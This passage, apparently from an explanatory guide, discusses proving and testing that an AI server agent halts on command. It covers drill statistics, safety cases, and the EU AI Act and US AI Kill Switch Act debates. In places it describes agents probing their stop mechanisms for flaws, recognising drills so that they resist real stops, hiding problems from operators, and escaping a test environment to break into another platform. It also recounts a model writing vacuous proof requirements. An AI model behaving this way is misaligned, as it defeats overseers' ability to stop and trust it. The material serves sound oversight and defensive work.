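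Hatfield-Dodds also complains that advocates defend the approach as feasible by limiting it to well-understood areas, then defend it as important by citing the dangers of AI in general. People could make the same mistake with a stop guarantee, which is feasible because it covers so little. A company could easily present "we can halt it within 60 seconds" as "it is safe".

Omohundro's replies to Dickson narrow the disagreement. Omohundro pointed out that engineers use simplified models to build bridges that stand for centuries, because they know where the models apply. He also denied wanting to prove things about large neural networks or to predict which DNA sequences are harmful. Instead, a simple gatekeeper would check each action before it took effect, and a DNA machine would make only sequences from an approved list. The server agent's three-tool harness is a gatekeeper of this kind, and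 Dickson's arguments hardly affect it. But Dickson was responding to claims that had actually been made, since the 2023 paper also held out the prospect of AI systems that provably never lie and never invent bioweapons.

The bridge comparison is weaker for stopping because an agent with a reason to avoid shutdown might search for a flaw in its stop mechanism, which wind and traffic can't do to a bridge. Omohundro accepts this and wants the models to include attackers. The (1 − ε)ⁿ formula then becomes hard to use, because a flaw that causes trouble by accident once in 10,000 runs could do so in every run once an agent has found it.

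Dickson expected AI to help much more with finding proofs than with building models, and later evidence supports this. Tegmark reports in *Provably Safe AI* (2025) that the success rate of automatic verification rose from 68 to 96 percent in a year. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) still describes trustworthy world models as "challenging to construct".

In Moon and Varshney's experiment, language models wrote both the requirements and the proofs, and Dafny accepted every final proof. In one version of the experiment, the language model could see the agent's code, but the template for the requirements had no place for some of the agent's actions. The model left the relevant field empty, so the safety requirement was true only because it had nothing to check. Three automatic tests for bad requirements failed to catch this.

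Dickson also asked how anyone can know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. The defence proposes digital signatures tied to the hardware. Each of the 40 servers could reject commands from any harness that lacks the verified version's signature. The company would then have to trust the chip that produces the signature, but that is still much easier than inspecting every machine.

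Proving that an agent stops therefore takes a much smaller world model than proving general safety, but only while the company requires little more than a halt. A cap on deletions adds one counter to the model. Requiring a safe stopping state adds the condition of every server. Requiring that nothing continues elsewhere adds suppliers, other companies' agents and every computer that could run a copy, and by then the model is almost as large as one for a no-harm requirement. Limiting the server agent to three tools keeps most of that out of the model, so it is more useful than a tighter proof of the 60-second limit.

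## Testing a stop mechanism and deciding whether to accept it

The company has calculated that the server agent halts within 51 seconds of a stop signal, but nobody has sent it one yet. Before the agent works on live servers, the company should test the stop mechanism in the five steps below. It should write down in advance which results would make it reject the system, because a team with a launch date can easily find excuses for a bad result.

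### Step 1: Check that the proved model matches the deployed version

The proof applies to one version of the harness with these settings: three tools, three attempts per server, limits of 20 and 30 seconds on calls, and a 20-second lease. An engineer can check that the live machine has the same version by comparing the two versions' *hashes*, short fingerprints that change if any part of a file changes. If the hashes differ, the system fails this step. The lease service, the timers on the 40 servers and the clean-up program need the same check.

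Matching fingerprints show that the company is running the right program, but the mathematical model may still describe that program incorrectly. To look for such errors, the engineer can record traces from trial runs and check that the model allows each one. A trace with a 34-second tool call, or with two tool calls in one attempt, shows that the model is wrong. The second call might come from a networking library that retries failed requests by default, in which case a run could exceed the two-hour limit.

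The proof that the harness halts holds whatever the language model outputs, so the model doesn't need a fingerprint for this purpose. A new model can still change how often the agent finishes its task.

### Step 2: Measure stop latency under full load

The tester sends stop signals during trial runs and uses a clock outside the system to measure the time until the last process on any server has ended.

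Signals sent at random will probably miss the worst case. If installers normally take 10 seconds, a tester can expect to see a time of at most 20 + 1 + 10 = 31 seconds. To test the full 51 seconds, the tester needs a dummy installer that hangs until its 30-second timer kills it. The signal must also come just after a lease renewal, and the installer must start just before the lease lapses.

Any measurement above the calculated maximum of 51 seconds is a failure, even if it meets the 60-second limit. A measurement of 54 seconds, for example, would mean that one of the calculation's assumptions is false, so the next measurement could be 70 seconds.

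The tester should repeat this with as many agents as the company will ever run at once, and stop them all together, because a small test can miss failures that appear only at scale. On 11 December 2024, OpenAI rolled out new software for collecting measurements from its server clusters. The software had worked on a small test cluster, but on large clusters it overloaded the control plane, which engineers use to manage a cluster, and OpenAI's services were unavailable or badly impaired for more than four hours. According to a summary on besthub.dev, the engineers couldn't quickly undo the change because they needed the control plane to do it. A stop command that passes through an overloaded control system could get stuck in the same way, so the tester should overload that system and then send the command.

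### Step 3: Make components fail on purpose

The same summary lists a lack of deliberate failure tests and recovery drills among the weaknesses behind the outage. For the server agent, these tests might include:

| What the tester does | What should happen | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts the network between the harness and the lease service | The agent halts within 51 seconds | The harness keeps working on an expired lease |
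| Restarts the lease service just after a stop signal | The run still halts and stays halted | The service has lost the stop signal and renews the lease |
| Suspends the harness for a minute | The servers refuse commands sent under the old lease | An installer starts after the lease has lapsed |
| Kills the harness at 5,000 seconds | The two-hour timer keeps counting | The timer starts again from zero |
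| Runs an installer that ignores requests to stop | The server's timer kills it and everything it started | One of its processes is still running |
| Cuts off access to the language model | The harness halts after a few failed calls | The harness spends up to 40 minutes on attempts that can't succeed |

One fault can disable several components, so the tester should also test these failures in combination. Six failures make 15 pairs, which a script can run overnight.

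The tests should also cover failure of the stop system itself. OpenAI built Control Room to halt model output if it goes down, and switching Control Room off would show whether the output halts.

The test software can be faulty too. One trial should use a harness with its stop function deliberately disabled. If the test software still reports a pass, the company can't trust any of its other passes.

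### Step 4: Hold unannounced drills

Even when a stop mechanism works perfectly, the people who should use it may fail to do so. In a drill, somebody outside the team stages a problem, such as a progress report that wrongly lists a server as updated, and measures the time from the start of the problem until the engineer on call stops the agent. In the OpenAI incident of 20 September 2026, the training run continued for hours after somebody had acknowledged the alert.

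When a drill fails, the reason is often mundane. The engineer's password has expired, or they wait for a manager's permission, or they stop the wrong run. Sometimes nobody notices the problem.

Drills should be unannounced, because if the team knows one is coming, somebody will have the right screen open. Some should take place outside office hours, which make up only about 40 of the week's 168 hours. A drill on live servers can cause damage, so one senior person should know about it in advance and be able to call it off.

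### Step 5: Repeat the tests after each change

A test result applies only to the system that the company tested. A new network switch or operating system can invalidate it as easily as a new harness can. This step typically fails when a report relies on old tests of a harness that has since changed. To prevent this, the company can store the fingerprints from step 1 with every result and treat the result as expired when any of them changes. Fingerprints don't detect changes in the engineering team, so the company also needs to run drills on a regular schedule.

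We can rule out some changes by calculation before running a test. For example, raising the limit on tool calls from 30 seconds to 40 would make the longest time to halt 20 + 1 + 40 = 61 seconds, which is over the limit for halting.

### What 3,000 successful drills show

If each drill fails independently with probability p, the chance that n drills all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.1 percent, the chance that 3,000 drills all succeed is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5 percent, and a higher failure rate would make it even smaller. So 3,000 drills without a failure support a failure rate below about 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence. In general, after n drills without a failure, the upper limit at that confidence level is about 3/n, as long as n is at least a few dozen.

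| Drills, all successful | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

If one drill fails, the company needs about 4,740 drills in total to support the same 0.1 percent limit. If it fixes the fault instead, it has a new version and has to start counting again.

A company that releases a new harness every week would have to run a drill every 3.4 minutes, day and night, to complete 3,000 before the next release. Only automatic trials on copies of the system can run that often. Drills that involve people are much rarer, so the evidence that engineers can stop the agent will always be much weaker than the evidence that the timers work. A year of successful monthly drills is consistent with the engineers failing about one time in five.

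The drills must also be independent. If the operator's console uses a security certificate that expires after 90 days, all 3,000 drills could succeed in the first week, yet every stop signal would fail on day 91. If conditions vary from day to day but hardly change within a day, 100 drills on each of 30 days give little more information than 30 drills. Drills on a healthy system may also give too low a failure rate, because real stop signals usually come when something has already gone wrong.

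### Systems that behave differently when tested

The calculation assumes that a drill is as likely to fail as a real stop. This isn't true of a system that can recognise a drill. In 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Repeating those tests would never have shown how much the cars polluted on the road.

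An AI system might do something similar without being programmed to. Suppose an agent obeys every stop signal it takes for a drill and resists a fraction r of those it takes for real. If it mistakes a fraction u of drills for real stops, the failure rate in drills is r × u. After 3,000 successful drills, the company can conclude that r × u is below about 0.1 percent. If u is 1 percent, the agent could still resist 10 percent of real stops. If the agent recognises every drill, u is zero and the drills give no information about r.

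Running more drills doesn't solve this, because nobody knows u. Making the drills realistic helps by raising u, but a capable agent may still notice details the tester overlooked.

The lease reduces the problem for the server agent, because the halt doesn't need the agent's cooperation. The drills then mainly test networks and timers, which behave the same in a drill as in a real halt unless somebody has programmed them otherwise. But drills can't show how often the agent would hide a problem so that the operator never sends a signal.

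### Putting the evidence into a safety case

Somebody must now decide whether the company's proof, calculation and several kinds of test results are enough. In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, companies set out this reasoning in a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised argument, strong enough to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting.

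The main claim for the server agent might be "in our network, at most one stop in 1,000 takes longer than 60 seconds". The safety case would divide this into smaller claims, each with its own evidence:

- The harness starts no new action after its lease lapses, whatever the model outputs. The evidence is the proof, together with the matching fingerprints.
- The lease, the clock error and the longest action add up to at most 51 seconds. The evidence is the calculation and the measurements under full load.
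- The agent still halts when parts of the system fail. The evidence is the deliberate failures and the automatic trials.
- Somebody sends the signal soon enough. The evidence is the unannounced drills.

It should also list the risks that no test covers, such as an undiscovered flaw in Linux, and explain why the company accepts them. The structure shows which parts of the argument new evidence affects. For example, a 54-second measurement would undermine the second claim but not the proof about the harness.

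Whether one failure in 1,000 is acceptable depends on how much harm a failure would do. If the company sends 20 stop signals a year, it can expect at most about one late halt in 50 years, which seems acceptable for 40 office servers but would not be for a chemical reactor.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applies the idea to the training of its most advanced models. OpenAI says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge as models improve, making it hard to be as rigorous as in aviation.

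卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, describes the guidelines in more detail. The documentation must cover how OpenAI trains the model to behave well, how it isolates the model from other systems and how it monitors the model. One of the things OpenAI wants its staff to track is whether a model recognises tests and adapts its behaviour to them. The review then goes as follows:

1. Somebody other than the authors writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk.
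2. The training team responds to it.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. If new information might invalidate the case, such as a newly found security hole, a prepared plan for pausing all affected runs takes effect immediately.

The dissent report and the individual vetoes are worth copying because one doubtful reviewer can stop a run without persuading the others. But the reviewers all work for OpenAI and have an interest in its success. The guidelines partly address this by giving internal oversight bodies access to the safety case and auditors enough access to check it. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

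卜 describes a rule that automatically pauses a run if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. This rule seems too weak. Somebody did acknowledge the alert in the incident eight days earlier, so the rule alone would not have paused that run. It would be safer to let a run continue only if somebody has judged the alert false.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets a stop requirement for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants or help run power supplies. The people overseeing such a system must be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state, using a stop button or similar procedure. This requirement was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, so suppliers need to check which date applies to their product.

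The U.S. House of Representatives received the AI Kill Switch Act as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026, and the bill was still a proposal in mid-November. If it doesn't become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. The table compares Article 14 with the sponsor's text of the bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026).

| | EU AI Act, Article 14 | AI Kill Switch Act |
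|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Suppliers of high-risk systems | Companies earning at least $500 million a year from AI systems that each took over $100 million of computing to develop |
| What they need | A way for the people in charge to halt the system in a safe state | The ability to stop the model's output, cut off or suspend users, and shut the system down |
| How fast | No time stated | No time in seconds. After an order, the company must confirm "as soon as practicable" that it has complied |
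| How officials check | The supplier assesses the product before sale, often without an outside inspector | The government audits the company after it confirms that it has carried out an order |

An engineer could not tell from either Article 14 or the bill whether 51 seconds is fast enough. Only Article 14 explicitly requires a safe state. The bill's list covers the model and its users, but not an installer the model has already started.

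The bill also doesn't require a company to test its switch before an emergency, although the Secretary of Homeland Security could add this requirement when writing the detailed rules. A company that breaks the rules on emergency orders could pay up to $20 million a day. But a violation caused by a technical defect doesn't count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, this would excuse a company whose switch failed in an emergency because of a bug, as long as it fixed the bug in that time.

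California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order on 18 September 2026 to speed up independent oversight of AI and advance the creation of a kill switch. An executive order directs state agencies, so California would ordinarily need a law or regulation to impose a stop time or an audit on AI developers in general.

### The dispute over government stop orders

The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to act after a "covered incident". These include an AI system sabotaging a lawful shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, or unintentionally causing ten deaths or $100 million of damage. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

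Critics doubt that officials would know what to shut down. In *AI Kill Switches* (2026), Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) point out that a stop can disconnect one chip or an entire data centre, and that broader stops cause more disruption. Officials would have to find out where the incident comes from, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to verify that it worked. The person in control may not work for the AI developer. If an agent has escaped onto other machines, stopping it might require a network operator's help, which the bill's emergency orders would not normally cover.

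In the Lawfare article *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. The bill does name an official and define the incidents, so their objection applies mainly to what an order under it would shut off.

The US government has already caused one such shutdown without this law. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't check the nationality of so many users, so the models became unavailable worldwide. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Alan Rozenshtein's conclusion in Lawfare that the government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent legal rules for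 using it. The case supports CSET's warning about disruption, since an order about some users affected all of them. It also supports passing a law with clear conditions, although H.R. 9917 would leave in place the export powers that Commerce used.

Other critics think the switch itself is dangerous. CyberScoop's opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* argues that compulsory kill switches would threaten the security of critical infrastructure. The Clipper Chip was a 1990s encryption chip with a built-in way for the US government to read messages. The comparison is fair to the extent that anyone who gained control of the switch could misuse it, as the saboteurs did with the Polish trains. But a company that runs a model on its own servers can already turn it off, so the bill mostly increases the number of people who can demand a stop. Washington Examiner's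 *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) dismisses the scenarios behind the bill as science fiction.

Lieu answers that AI systems are already causing incidents. In an interview reported in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), he cited unauthorised hacks of other companies by advanced models. OpenAI's models, for example, had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. Lieu also said that the bill wouldn't slow down companies' work on their models, and compared it to car crash testing. The comparison is misleading because manufacturers crash-test cars before anyone is in danger, and the bill requires no such test of the switch.

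The bill addresses some of the concerns about disruption. An order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, and the Secretary must report it to Congress. The company can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. But asking for reconsideration doesn't suspend the order, and the Secretary has five days to respond, so a hospital that relied on the model could be without it for a week. When writing the general rules, the Secretary must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and the option of moving users to a backup or an earlier model. Adding both requirements to the section on emergency orders, which lacks them, would address the critics' concerns better than the crash-test comparison does.

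The bill also leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Lieu called them "a difficult problem" because a company that has released one can no longer fix the copies other people run.
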